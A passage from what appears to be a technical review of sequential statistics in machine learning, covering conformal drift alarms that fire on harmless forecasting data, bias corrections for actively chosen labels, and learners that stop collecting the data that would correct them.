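2. Turn the score into a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as large, counting the new one and breaking ties at random. If the new error is the largest of 100, the p-value is at most 0.01.
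3. Bet on the p-value. A common bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by ε × p^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, so the average multiplier is 1. Wealth starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. By Ville's inequality, an exchangeable stream then has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm.

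An alarm is evidence that the data aren't exchangeable, but not necessarily that the model is getting worse. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with medical spending data. After a change in the mix of people, the model's 90% prediction sets covered more than before, but the standard alarm still went off. Alarms can also miss drastic changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs one that leaves the p-values uniform, so no bet on them can detect it.

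### Alarms in every run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, built such an alarm into a forecasting system and fixed the design before running it. Three large forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, predicted the next 96 values of a series. The models stayed frozen, while a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate after each observation, learned to correct their forecasts. The alarm's scores were the filter's errors, scaled by the filter's prediction of their size, so the same errors guided the corrections and triggered the alarm.

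Han and Qu used five public data streams, covering weather, electricity use, road traffic and two sets of transformer readings. They ran three versions of the system on each stream with each model, using three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs without deliberately corrupted data. If the scores had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs with an alarm would have been at most about 7, but all 135 had alarms. The median first alarm came at step 460, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

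The 135 runs reuse the same five streams, so they are weaker evidence than 135 independent runs would be. Weather and traffic also change over time, so some of the alarms may have detected real changes. Two further experiments help show whether they did.

In one experiment, Han and Qu fed the alarm exchangeable synthetic scores with no learner involved. At most 1 of 60 runs had an alarm, so the alarm's construction doesn't explain the result. In the other, they ran the complete system on synthetic data made of a fixed pattern plus independent noise. The data didn't drift, but all 60 runs had an alarm within the first 67 steps.

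### How the response made forecasts worse

Each alarm made the filter learn faster, on the assumption that the world had changed. The system multiplied the filter's uncertainty about its corrections by four and its allowance for future change by ten, then let the second increase fade over 50 steps.

On the weather stream, forecasts were accurate for about 18,400 steps, then the filter briefly became unstable and made large errors. The alarm sounded every five to ten steps, and each alarm restarted the response, so the boost never fell below eightfold. With TimesFM 2.5, the largest squared error was about 115,500, compared with 9,800 for the same filter without an alarm. The average squared error over the whole run rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, errors grew so large that all six runs hit a preset limit and stopped.

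The filter's errors were in fact rising at that point, so the collapse was due as much to the response as to the alarm. When Han and Qu tested the response's parts separately, multiplying the uncertainty by four reproduced the collapse, while the tenfold boost alone never caused one. The collapse also depended on an unrealistic setting, in which the filter received all 96 future values immediately after making its forecast. When the values arrived 96 steps late, none of the nine weather runs collapsed, but their final error was still about 1.4 to 2.4 times the error without an alarm.

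The most useful part of the system, a limit on how much any single extreme error could influence the filter, had no guarantee. When isolated spikes corrupted 5% of the labels, the unprotected filter's error rose by 332% on one transformer stream and 373% on traffic. With the limit and no drift response, the increases were 15% and 11%. The limit did not protect the filter against long-lasting corruption.

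### What broke exchangeability

The same two researchers and two colleagues looked for the causes in a follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). One cause they identify is how forecasters score their predictions. Two 96-hour forecasts made at noon and 1 p.m. share 95 of their 96 hourly outcomes, so one unusual hour affects 96 scores in a row.

They prove that this breaks exchangeability even if the scoring uses the true average outcomes and the true noise level. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair of scores is related in the same way. Here, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, so neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99 while scores 96 steps apart are independent. High scores therefore come in long runs, so the gambler wins many bets in a row on largely the same noise.

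To measure the effect, Han and colleagues compared overlapping labels with labels given fresh noise for each forecast, keeping everything else the same. They used the textbook version of the alarm, which keeps all past scores and never resets the gambler's wealth. The counts vary slightly with the random numbers used to break ties.

| Scores in the simulation | Fresh noise for each forecast | Overlapping labels |
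|---|---|---|
| From the true values | 2 or 3 of 60 runs reached the threshold | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| From a filter that keeps learning | 1 or 2 of 60 | 54 or 55 of 60 |

Overlap is a problem for other betting methods too. Multiplying wealth after each bet is justified only if the previous bet has been settled, and a 96-step forecast takes 96 steps to settle. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) makes a similar point about calibration tests, where the usual product of bets is no longer anytime-valid when forecasts are made more than one step ahead.

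The drift-free experiment used fresh noise for each forecast, so overlap can't explain its alarms. Han and colleagues traced them to the filter's estimate of the noise level, which was still settling when monitoring began. As the estimate fell towards the true value, the average score rose from about 90 to 96. That rise was less than half the normal spread of the scores, but it made new scores larger than most earlier ones. Each of the 11 versions of the system that kept learning the noise level after the standard warm-up had alarms in all 60 runs. The eight versions that held it fixed each had alarms in one to three runs. Extending the warm-up from 500 steps to 2,000 eliminated the alarms.

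Holding the noise estimate fixed didn't work on the real streams, where all 45 runs still had alarms. The errors of the frozen models, with no filter, also reached the alarm threshold in all 45 runs, so the failure doesn't require adaptation. Forecast errors on real data tend to persist, so a model that is too low this hour is often too low the next. Scoring only one forecast distance at a time removes the direct overlap, but at a typical distance 72 of 90 runs still reached the threshold.

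A stricter threshold didn't help either. Han and colleagues replayed 90 runs with the threshold raised from 20 to a million, and every run still had an alarm. They also tried detectors with a weaker guarantee, which limits only how soon the first false alarm comes on average, and these raised alarms in every run too. Newer theory for such detectors, including *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), still assumes independent data before the change.

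### Lasting changes that adaptation hides

The same alarm can also miss a change that matters. Partway through each run, Han and colleagues shifted all later labels by a fixed amount. The filter learned the shift within 96 steps. On the four streams other than weather, its scores rose to 1.6 to 5.5 times their usual level, then fell to 0.2 to 1.2 times that level over the next 96 steps. The frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for at least 2,000 steps.

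A detector that read every 96th score found the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen models' errors. It found the shift in none of the 45 runs when it used the filter's errors. It gave no alarms during the same period in the 45 matching runs without a shift.

The filter should adapt when the world has changed, but if a sensor has failed, it learns to predict the faulty readings. The alarm can't distinguish these cases, which require opposite responses. Switching to the frozen model after an alarm cut the error by about a third when the shift was a temporary fault in the labels. When the change was real, switching raised the error to 6.7 times that of the filter left alone if labels were available immediately, and to about twice if they were delayed.

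### How far the evidence reaches

This is consistent with Ville's inequality, because alarms were about as rare as it requires when the scores were exchangeable. The alarm on the real scores was correct in a narrow sense, since those scores weren't exchangeable.

The evidence comes from one research group, one kind of task and five streams. The main experiments use one family of adapters, although a simpler adapter trained by gradient descent also reached the threshold in all 45 runs. The Kalman filter wasn't a good choice, because with realistic feedback it was less accurate than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. Another published method, ORCA, improved on the frozen models in all 12 cases outside the weather stream. The proof about overlap applies more widely, to the sum of squared errors in any forecast that covers at least two steps. How often alarms occur in other systems is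 unknown.

The results also don't carry over directly to confidence sequences for a bandit's arms, because these sequences don't require exchangeability. Overlapping rewards could still violate their assumption that past rewards don't change an arm's expected reward. If a shop changes its prices daily and counts the next 30 days of sales as each day's reward, consecutive rewards share 29 days of sales, so earlier sales partly reveal the next reward.

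### Weighted bets for shifts in the inputs

One approach is to test a hypothesis that allows harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues compute the p-values with the same kind of weights used to correct prediction sets when the mix of inputs changes. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and the reweighting starts when it detects a change. If the main martingale raises an alarm but the input martingale doesn't, the likely cause is a change in how labels depend on inputs.

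On the medical-spending data, the weighted alarm did not go off after the harmless change. On three datasets with harmful changes, it went off after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks how often prediction sets miss the true value. The ordinary conformal alarm was just as fast, so the weights reduced unnecessary alarms without slowing detection.

The first versions of the paper contained an error in the main theorem. The corrected version adds a condition: each new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that this doesn't affect their experiments. The condition matters for learners that choose their own data, because a learner that gives more weight to recent results would generally break it.

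Han and colleagues replayed the weighted method on their forecasting streams, and it reached the threshold in all 180 runs, in 141 of them before the reweighting could begin. Weights correct for a different mix of inputs, but the main problem here was that the errors depended on one another. The replay used their own summary of the inputs, so other versions of the method might do better.

### Bets against a set of models

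*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) does not assume exchangeability. For each possible history, the user specifies which probability distributions are acceptable for the next observation. The monitor may place only bets that are fair or unfavourable under all of these distributions. The guarantee then holds however the next observation depends on the past, including on the agent's own actions.

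In their example, a robot on a line tries to move left or right, and the model gives each move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. For moves to the right, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. At the highest success probability the model allows, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is allowed. In reality, wind raises the success rate to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. The monitor's wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right.

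A monitor that ignored direction could miss this fault. If the robot moves left and right equally often, its overall success rate is 0.75, in the middle of the acceptable range. The faults a monitor can find therefore depend on what it records.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 problems in 23 environments, and their new design generally detected mismatches faster than earlier designs. The method requires a finite number of possible observations. Someone also has to supply the acceptable set, which must be narrow enough to expose real faults but wide enough that harmless errors in the model don't set off alarms.

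*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead tests whether a continuously updated model's average loss has risen above its original level. That is closer to what users want to know, but the method assumes an independent stream of data.

### Using fewer scores

When labels overlap, the simplest fix is to use only every 96th score. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee in their simulation when the scores come from the true values. They have no proof for a filter that keeps learning, because each of its scores still depends on all the earlier labels.

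On the real streams, thinning reduced the share of replays that reached the threshold to 3% or 4%, compared with 63% to 67% for the same number of consecutive scores. The share was higher on the weather stream, at 13% to 19%. Thinning also didn't remove the dependence in the frozen models' errors, and 26 of 45 clean runs still reached the threshold.

Thinning the scores slows detection. On hourly data, the monitor gets one score every four days. After the lasting shift, the thinned alarm on the filter's scores typically took between 640 and 8,437 steps to sound, depending on the setting.

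An analyst can use all the data by running 96 tests side by side, each on every 96th score from a different starting point, and averaging their wealth. The average needs a correction because the tests' bets settle at different times. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) divides the average by e × log h for forecasts h steps ahead. With h = 96, this raises the alarm threshold from 20 to about 248. The correction accounts only for overlap, and errors that persist for other reasons can still make the individual tests invalid.

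### Testing the alarm on harmless data

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims an anytime-valid guarantee for a deployed monitor also run it on data known to be harmless. This null-calibration control should use the actual software and run for as long as the real system will. They also recommend publishing the number of alarms on clean data and checking whether the scores depend on one another.

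Their alarm passed the control when they fed it synthetic scores directly, but failed when the scores came from the complete system. With a longer warm-up, the complete system would also have passed, because the synthetic data had no overlapping labels, but the alarm would still have failed on the real streams. A useful control therefore has to reproduce the learner, the overlapping labels and the typical persistence of errors. It also needs many runs, because one alarm in 60 is compatible with a true alarm rate of nearly 8%.

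A monitor can pass such a test because it can't detect anything. In one replay, a single bet with ε = 0.1 set off alarms in only five of 90 clean runs, close to the expected limit. But this bet loses money whenever the p-value is above 0.077. By the point in the run where Han and colleagues introduced their lasting shift, the gambler's wealth was too low to recover to 20 within 960 steps, however unusual the new scores were. Developers therefore also need to run the monitor on data with a known fault and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm.

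## Whether selection bias matters in active learning

Checking a deployed model takes labelled data, which is often expensive because a radiologist may have to read each scan or a laboratory may have to measure each protein. To use fewer labels, an active learner requests them where its model's predictions are uncertain, so difficult and unusual cases are far more common in its labelled data than in the population. Whether this selection bias makes the trained model worse depends on the model, but the reported error and calibration are usually wrong unless someone corrects for how the learner chose which cases to label.

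### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Some early active learners could settle on the wrong classifier even with unlimited labels, because they assumed that one of the available classifiers fitted the data perfectly. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, removed that assumption. Their algorithm handles cases as they arrive:

1. The learner looks at a case's features and sets a probability p of requesting its label, using anything it has seen so far.
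2. It requests the label with that probability, and gives each labelled case a weight of 1/p.
3. It picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss.

A case with a 20% chance of selection therefore counts five times. As with inverse-propensity weighting, the weighted loss of any fixed classifier equals its true loss on average, and the proof again uses a martingale.

Small probabilities make the estimate noisy. If there are H classifiers and p never falls below p_min, then after T cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's weighted loss is within

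(√2/p_min) × √((log H + log(2/δ))/T)

of its true loss. With 1,000 classifiers, 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.015 when the learner requests every label and 0.15 when p can fall to 0.1.

Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore set p according to how much good classifiers disagree about a case. The learner keeps every classifier whose weighted loss is close to the lowest, and sets p to the largest difference between their losses on the new case. When they nearly agree, p is small, but this does little harm because the case barely affects the choice between them. The method still needs many labels when even the best classifier is often wrong, because the number needed grows in proportion to that classifier's loss.

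### Four points and two labels

Most applications start with a fixed pool of unlabelled cases, and the learner never labels the same case twice. Weights of 1/p are then wrong, because each choice changes which cases remain. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for this setting. If the learner labels M of N cases and picks the m-th with probability q, that case's weight is

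1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

They call the weighted average the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). When the learner picks at random, every weight is 1.

Suppose a pool holds one hard case and three easy ones. A fixed model has a loss of 5 on the hard case and 1 on each easy case, so its true average loss is 2. The learner labels two cases, and at each step it is three times as likely to pick the hard case as any particular easy one.

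| Cases labelled, in order | Probability | Plain average | Weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, easy | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 and 1 | 2.17 |
| Easy, hard | 0.3 | 3 | 1.33 and 0.56 | 2.06 |
| Easy, easy | 0.2 | 1 | 1.33 and 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Average over many runs | | 2.6 | | 2.0 |

The plain average is 30% too high, and the weights remove the bias. They also make the estimate less noisy here, with a standard deviation of 0.25 compared with 1.0 for two cases picked at random. If the learner picked cases in proportion to their losses, the weighted estimate would be exactly 2 in every run.

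The weights can also add noise. Suppose the learner misjudges the pool and is three times as likely to pick each easy case as the hard one. The weighted average still has a mean of 2 over many runs, but it is 0.83 in 77% of them and at least 5.5 in the rest, so its standard deviation rises to 2.15.

Like other methods that divide by propensities, this one needs some randomness in the learner's choices.

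### When the model is too simple

Farquhar and colleagues first trained a linear regression on curved data, where the fitted line depends on which points are labeled because a straight line can't follow a curve. With their weights, the line was close to the best possible one after only a few labels, while unweighted training gave too much influence to unusual points.

The harm can be large when the learner trusts the wrong model. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fitted a straight line to data from the curve

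y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² + noise.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the curve rises from 1 to a peak of 3 and falls back to 1. The best straight line is flat at 2.33, with an average squared error of 0.36. If the relationship were a straight line, the most informative places to measure would be the two ends. A learner that measures only there fits a flat line at 1, with an average squared error of 2.13, six times as large.

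More data from the ends won't help. With 100 labels and a noise variance of 0.1, the usual 95% interval for the line's height at x = 2 runs from about 0.94 to 1.06, but the true height is 3. The learner also has no reason to sample the middle, because measurements there are less informative under its model. Weights can't repair this dataset because it has no labels from the middle, but they could if the learner had taken some labels at random.

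This example also limits the Bayesian argument that a posterior needs no correction for selection bias. The physicist David MacKay used that argument to dismiss the bias in 1992, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the model is correct.

But an unrepresentative sample isn't always harmful. Tang and colleagues split a model's squared error into three parts: the error of the best available model, the learned model's distance from it, and a term for whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other. The third part is zero for an ordinary straight-line fit, but it can be negative for nonlinear models, meaning the errors partly cancel.

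They tested this in simulations of a polynomial, sound sources and drug levels in blood. The standard method picks the most informative query. In the sound-source task, its error rose slightly as data accumulated, even though its sample came to resemble the test cases more closely. Their own method also looked for queries that might make the errors cancel. It had the lowest error in all three tasks, although its sample was the least representative in the sound and drug tasks.

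### When the model can fit every label

Neural networks gave the opposite result from linear regression. Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters to classify handwritten digits from a version of the MNIST dataset that they had altered to have noisy labels and unequal numbers of each digit. Correcting the bias made the network slightly worse on test images. The result was similar or slightly worse with clothing images, another type of network and a balanced set of digits.

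They explain this by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training labels better than new ones, which makes its average training loss too low, while selecting hard cases makes it too high. In the digit experiment the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled, so removing one meant the other was no longer offset. In linear regression, overfitting was small compared with selection bias, and the correction helped. With clothing images, overfitting was much larger than selection bias. These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish that cancellation caused the better test results.

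Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, cite this finding and argue that reweighting doesn't address the real problem, because it still treats the labelled cases as independent. Their correction adds the probability of the learner's selections to the training objective. After 100 labels, this raised accuracy by a relative 6% on average when the learner requested one label at a time, and by 10.5% when it requested ten. In one experiment on digits with batches of ten, accuracy rose from 48% to 64%.

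This doesn't show that selection bias was the problem. The probability of the learner's selections shouldn't affect the likelihood, by the Bayesian cancellation argument. In practice, the added term rewards the network for remaining uncertain about the cases it has already labelled. That could improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, which would be consistent with the 2021 explanation.

The evidence is still narrow. The 2021 tests used small networks and simple images, and most of the newer comparisons used test sets of 300 to 500 cases. We can't learn much from them about large, extensively pretrained models.

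### Why the reported figures are wrong

In the four-case pool, the plain average overstated the loss of a model that had nothing to do with the choice of labels. If a developer measures error on the labels used to train the model, overfitting lowers the estimate and selection raises it, so the estimate may be too high, too low or correct by chance. LURE removes only the selection bias, so *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021) measures overfitting by comparing the LURE-corrected training loss with the loss on test data.

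Calibration can look wrong for a similar reason. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 diagnoses. It is right in 95% of the 800 routine cases and 70% of the 200 unusual ones, or 90% overall. An active learner requests labels for 80 unusual cases and 20 routine ones, and the model is right in 75% of these 100. The developer measures a calibration error of 15 percentage points, although the model's confidence matches its accuracy over all 1,000 cases. Lowering its confidence to 75% would make it underconfident overall. Weighting each labeled routine case by 40 and each unusual one by 2.5 brings the measured accuracy back to 90%.

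If the learner selected cases only by the model's stated confidence, the selection would not change accuracy at each confidence level. The expected calibration error could still change, because it averages over confidence levels and the sample would contain them in different proportions.

### Choosing labels to measure a finished model

The same weights are useful when labels are used to evaluate a fixed model. In active testing, a second model, called a surrogate, predicts where the fixed model will have a high loss, and the tester tends to label those cases. LURE then corrects the average loss for this selection. Overfitting isn't a concern, because nobody trains the evaluated model on these labels.

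Active testing has an obvious use in evaluating language models, since experts may have to grade their answers. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the surrogate could be smaller than the model under test and didn't need updating as labels arrived. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports matching the precision of random sampling with an average of 22.9% fewer expert labels.

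A poor surrogate can cancel the benefit. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) compared methods over 1,000 runs of up to 500 labels each. On two sets of photographs, random sampling estimated the loss more accurately than LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted losses poorly.

Their remedy uses a separate model to guess every label in the pool, and works out what the loss would be if each guess were right. It then adjusts each true loss by subtracting that case's guessed loss and adding the average guessed loss. These adjustments average zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased. If the guessed losses in the four-case pool are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the adjusted losses are 2.75 for the hard case and 1.75 for each easy one. They still average 2 but vary much less. The standard deviation falls from 2.15 to about 1.0, even with the misjudged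 selection probabilities.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derived large-sample confidence intervals for this estimate and for LURE. Earlier intervals for LURE had no guarantee and used a bootstrap that ignored the dependence between selections. The new method reached its 90% coverage target on all four datasets for which they show results, usually with fewer labels than the other methods.

### Surveys, censuses and proteins

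In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use actively chosen labels to estimate population quantities such as an average or a regression coefficient. For an average, they use the AIPW estimate from adaptive experiments, with labelling in place of treatment and predictions from a machine-learning model. The best rule labels each case with probability proportional to the typical size of the model's error, which a second model can predict.

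The savings are reductions in the number of labels needed for equally narrow intervals. The first column uses random labelling with no model as the baseline, and the second uses random labelling with the same model's predictions.

| Quantity estimated | Saving against no model | Saving against random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
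| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | Over 75% | 20% to 25% |

Coverage was at or near the 90% target in each case. In the Biden survey, most of the reduction in labels came from the predictions. Where ordinary sampling would need 100 labels, random labelling with predictions would need about 20, and active labelling about 15. In the census data, the figures are about 50 and 20, so choosing which points to label mattered much more.

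The model can learn during the survey, as long as its prediction and the labelling probability are fixed before each answer arrives. The interval also requires the model and the labelling rule to stabilise eventually, similar to the stability condition for bandits.

A confidently wrong model makes the interval wide, because dividing an error by a labelling probability of 1% multiplies it by 100. When Zrnic and Candès trained their initial model on only ten survey answers, active labelling could do worse than random labelling. When they updated the model after every 100 new answers, active labelling needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random labelling. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, still describe the framework as brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and propose learning a labelling rule that minimises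 the variance of the final estimate.

### Keeping a limit on risk while labelling

These intervals are for a sample size chosen in advance. A company that adjusts a deployed system as labels arrive needs a guarantee that holds the whole time. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) provides one for systems with an adjustable level of caution, such as an image classifier that can list more or fewer possible labels.

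Suppose the company wants at most 10% of the lists to miss the true label. For each setting, a gambler bets against the claim that the miss rate is 10% or more, by multiplying her wealth after each image by

1 + λ × (0.1 − miss/q),

where q is the probability of requesting the label, λ is the size of her bet, and "miss" is 1 if a requested label turns out to be missing from the list and 0 otherwise. With q = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, a labelled miss multiplies her wealth by 0.68 and anything else multiplies it by 1.01. The average multiplier is exactly 1 when the true miss rate is 10%. If the true rate is 2%, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 400 images, of which about 120 are labelled.

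The system starts with the most cautious setting and moves to shorter lists only when the gambler has reached 20 for every setting it passes. Testing many settings needs no extra correction, because the system can exceed the limit only if the gambler wins her bet at the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. The chance of that is at most 5%.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, labelling 30% of cases on average. In both tests, fewer than 5% of runs ever exceeded the 10% risk limit. For the same number of labels, choosing uncertain cases allowed less cautious settings than labelling every case or a random 30%. The guarantee requires the incoming cases to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover a system whose decisions change which cases arrive next.

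## Whether the learner ever collects the data that would correct it

Every method so far works with the results a learner has collected. If the learner drops a good option after a few unlucky results, it stops collecting the data that would reveal the mistake. It can then keep making the wrong choice forever, even if its intervals are valid.

### One failure and no second try

Suppose a clinic knows from long experience that drug A works for 50% of patients. Drug B is new and actually works for 70%. The clinic's software starts with a uniform prior over B's success rate, so its estimate for B is also 50%. It always recommends the drug with the higher estimate, and picks B if they tie.

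With probability 0.3, B fails for its first patient. If that happens, the estimate for B drops to 1/3, and every later patient gets A. Results from A give no information about B, so the estimate for B never changes after that. The 95% posterior interval for B runs from about 0.01 to 0.84. It contains the true value of 0.7 but never narrows.

The software can also drop B later, as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes. The chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If it does, the clinic loses 20 recoveries per 100 patients from then on.

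The posterior is correct because the rule for choosing drugs cancels out of it. After the single failure, it still gives a 25% probability that B is better than A. The software does not use that probability because it compares only the two estimates. If the clinic could learn B's true rate and switch only if B were better, it would expect to gain about four recoveries per 100 patients. With many patients still to come, trying B a few more times would be worth the risk of fewer recoveries at first.

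Further use of B would have corrected an overestimate, which is the same asymmetry that biases the averages of bandit arms downward.

### Why planning ahead isn't enough

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a learner that does take the value of information into account. The learner is a seller who has a few possible prices and doesn't know how well the product sells at each. Even a seller who follows the best possible plan may never find out, and can settle permanently on the wrong price. Economists call this incomplete learning. Later work extended the result to sellers with a much wider choice of actions.

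The clinic example shows why this happens. Suppose the clinic values each patient's recovery at 90% of the previous patient's. Under the best plan, it gives up on B for good if B fails for the first two patients, which happens in 9% of runs. By then the estimate for B is 25%, so trying it again loses a quarter of a recovery on average, and the possible benefits are too far in the future to make up for that loss. A clinic that discounted later recoveries less would try B more times, but with any fixed discount, a long enough run of early failures would still make it give up on B.

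### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theorists have studied the same problem with several players. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

For example, a bakery might stay out of a town because it expects the existing bakery to start a price war, when the existing bakery would actually share the market. It never opens a shop there, so it never finds out. This couldn't happen in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice must be best against what the others would actually do.

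Reasoning can sometimes replace experience. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine studied players who use what they know about their opponents' payoffs. If the newcomer knows that its rival would earn less from a price war than from sharing the market, it can infer that a war is unlikely. The clinic can't predict a drug's effects this way, because a drug has no motives.

Unlike the clinic and the bakery, some learners use a model that excludes the truth. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the strategies and beliefs such learners can settle on. Each player's strategy is best given his belief, and his belief is the one that fits the data best among those his model allows. The paper measures fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. The player's strategy affects which data he sees, and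 therefore which belief fits best.

Suppose a shop gets its goods for free and sells an average of 10 − 2 × price items a day. The owner is certain that average sales are a − price, and estimates only a. At a price of 3.33 she sells 3.33 items a day on average, so she estimates a at 6.67. Under her model, the best price is half of a, which is again 3.33.

Her sales forecasts are right on average every day, and more data only makes her more confident in her estimate of a. But she earns 11.1 a day, when a price of 2.50 would bring in 12.5. Her model predicts that the lower price would earn only 10.4. Trying other prices wouldn't be enough to correct her, because she would also have to notice the model's poor fit and let the slope vary.

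### Agreement about the path taken

A famous theorem seems to promise that enough data will correct any reasonable learner. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved it in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets it out. Let Q and P be two probability distributions over an endless stream of observations. If every event that has positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then with probability one under Q,

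the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event → 0

as the observations accumulate. This holds even for events that concern the entire infinite future. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible.

If Q is the truth and P is the learner's view, the learner's forecasts become correct. The observations needn't be independent, so they can include the results of the learner's own choices. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem in 1993 to argue that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about how play will continue. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) gives a version based on betting. If two forecasters' predictions don't converge, a gambler can discredit at least one of the forecasters by winning money against that forecaster's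 predictions.

A uniform prior would fail this condition even if the clinic gave B to everyone, because it gives zero probability to a long-run success rate of exactly 70%, the true rate. Forecasts of the whole infinite future would therefore never merge with the truth, but the forecast for the next patient would still approach 70%.

The theorem also covers only what the learner goes on to observe. Once the clinic drops B, it sees how patients respond to A, and forecasts that correctly, but it never sees how the same patients would have responded to B. Two clinics that give everyone A could agree about every future observation and still disagree forever about whether B works for 10% of patients or 45%.

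### What forced exploration buys and costs

The simplest remedy is to make the learner try every option now and then. Suppose the clinic picks a drug at random for one patient in ten and otherwise follows its estimates. Each drug then always has at least a 5% chance of being picked, so the clinic keeps getting results for B. If B failed for its first patient, it needs another 2.5 tries on average for its successes to equal its failures, which takes about 50 patients.

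Even after the clinic has correctly settled on B, random choices continue to give A to 5% of patients, which loses one recovery per 100 patients. The purely greedy rule eventually loses 20 per 100 in 43% of runs and none in the rest, an average of 8.6. The clinic can reduce its losses by exploring less over time. If the chance of a random choice falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of patients so far, the number of random choices still grows without limit, but the average loss per patient from them shrinks to zero.

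Exploration makes less sense when one bad try can cause lasting harm. It also requires individuals to risk a worse result for the benefit of others. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies people who each see the results of everyone before them and choose whatever looks best for themselves, much as customers do with online reviews. The group behaves like a greedy learner and can permanently miss the best option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews earlier results and reports that such failures remain substantially likely even when the group starts with many samples of each option, and that mild optimism or pessimism doesn't prevent them.

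Greedy learners succeed in some problems. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition for success when the set of possible reward structures is finite. Roughly, learning a worse option's true average must be enough to reveal that it is worse. If the clinic knew that one of the two drugs worked for 70% of patients, A's record of 50% would show that B was better. Problems that meet this condition are easy enough that almost any algorithm succeeds, so exploration is unnecessary.

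A greedy learner can also earn good rewards when there are very many arms. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this "free" exploration, because the learner can drop several good arms through bad luck and still find another. In its experiments, greedy beat leading algorithms. But high rewards don't make the learner's estimates of the dropped arms accurate, and an analyst who wants to know how good those arms are has only a few results from each.

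### Values inflated by taking the maximum

A bandit learner estimates each arm from that arm's own rewards. Many reinforcement learners instead estimate an action's value partly from their other estimates. In Q-learning, the value of an action is the total reward the learner expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. After each step, the learner moves its estimate towards

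reward + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions),

where γ is the discount factor.

The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. If the same error entered at every step and the discount factor γ were 0.9, the overestimate would grow to 4.5 as the estimate for each step fed into the one before it.

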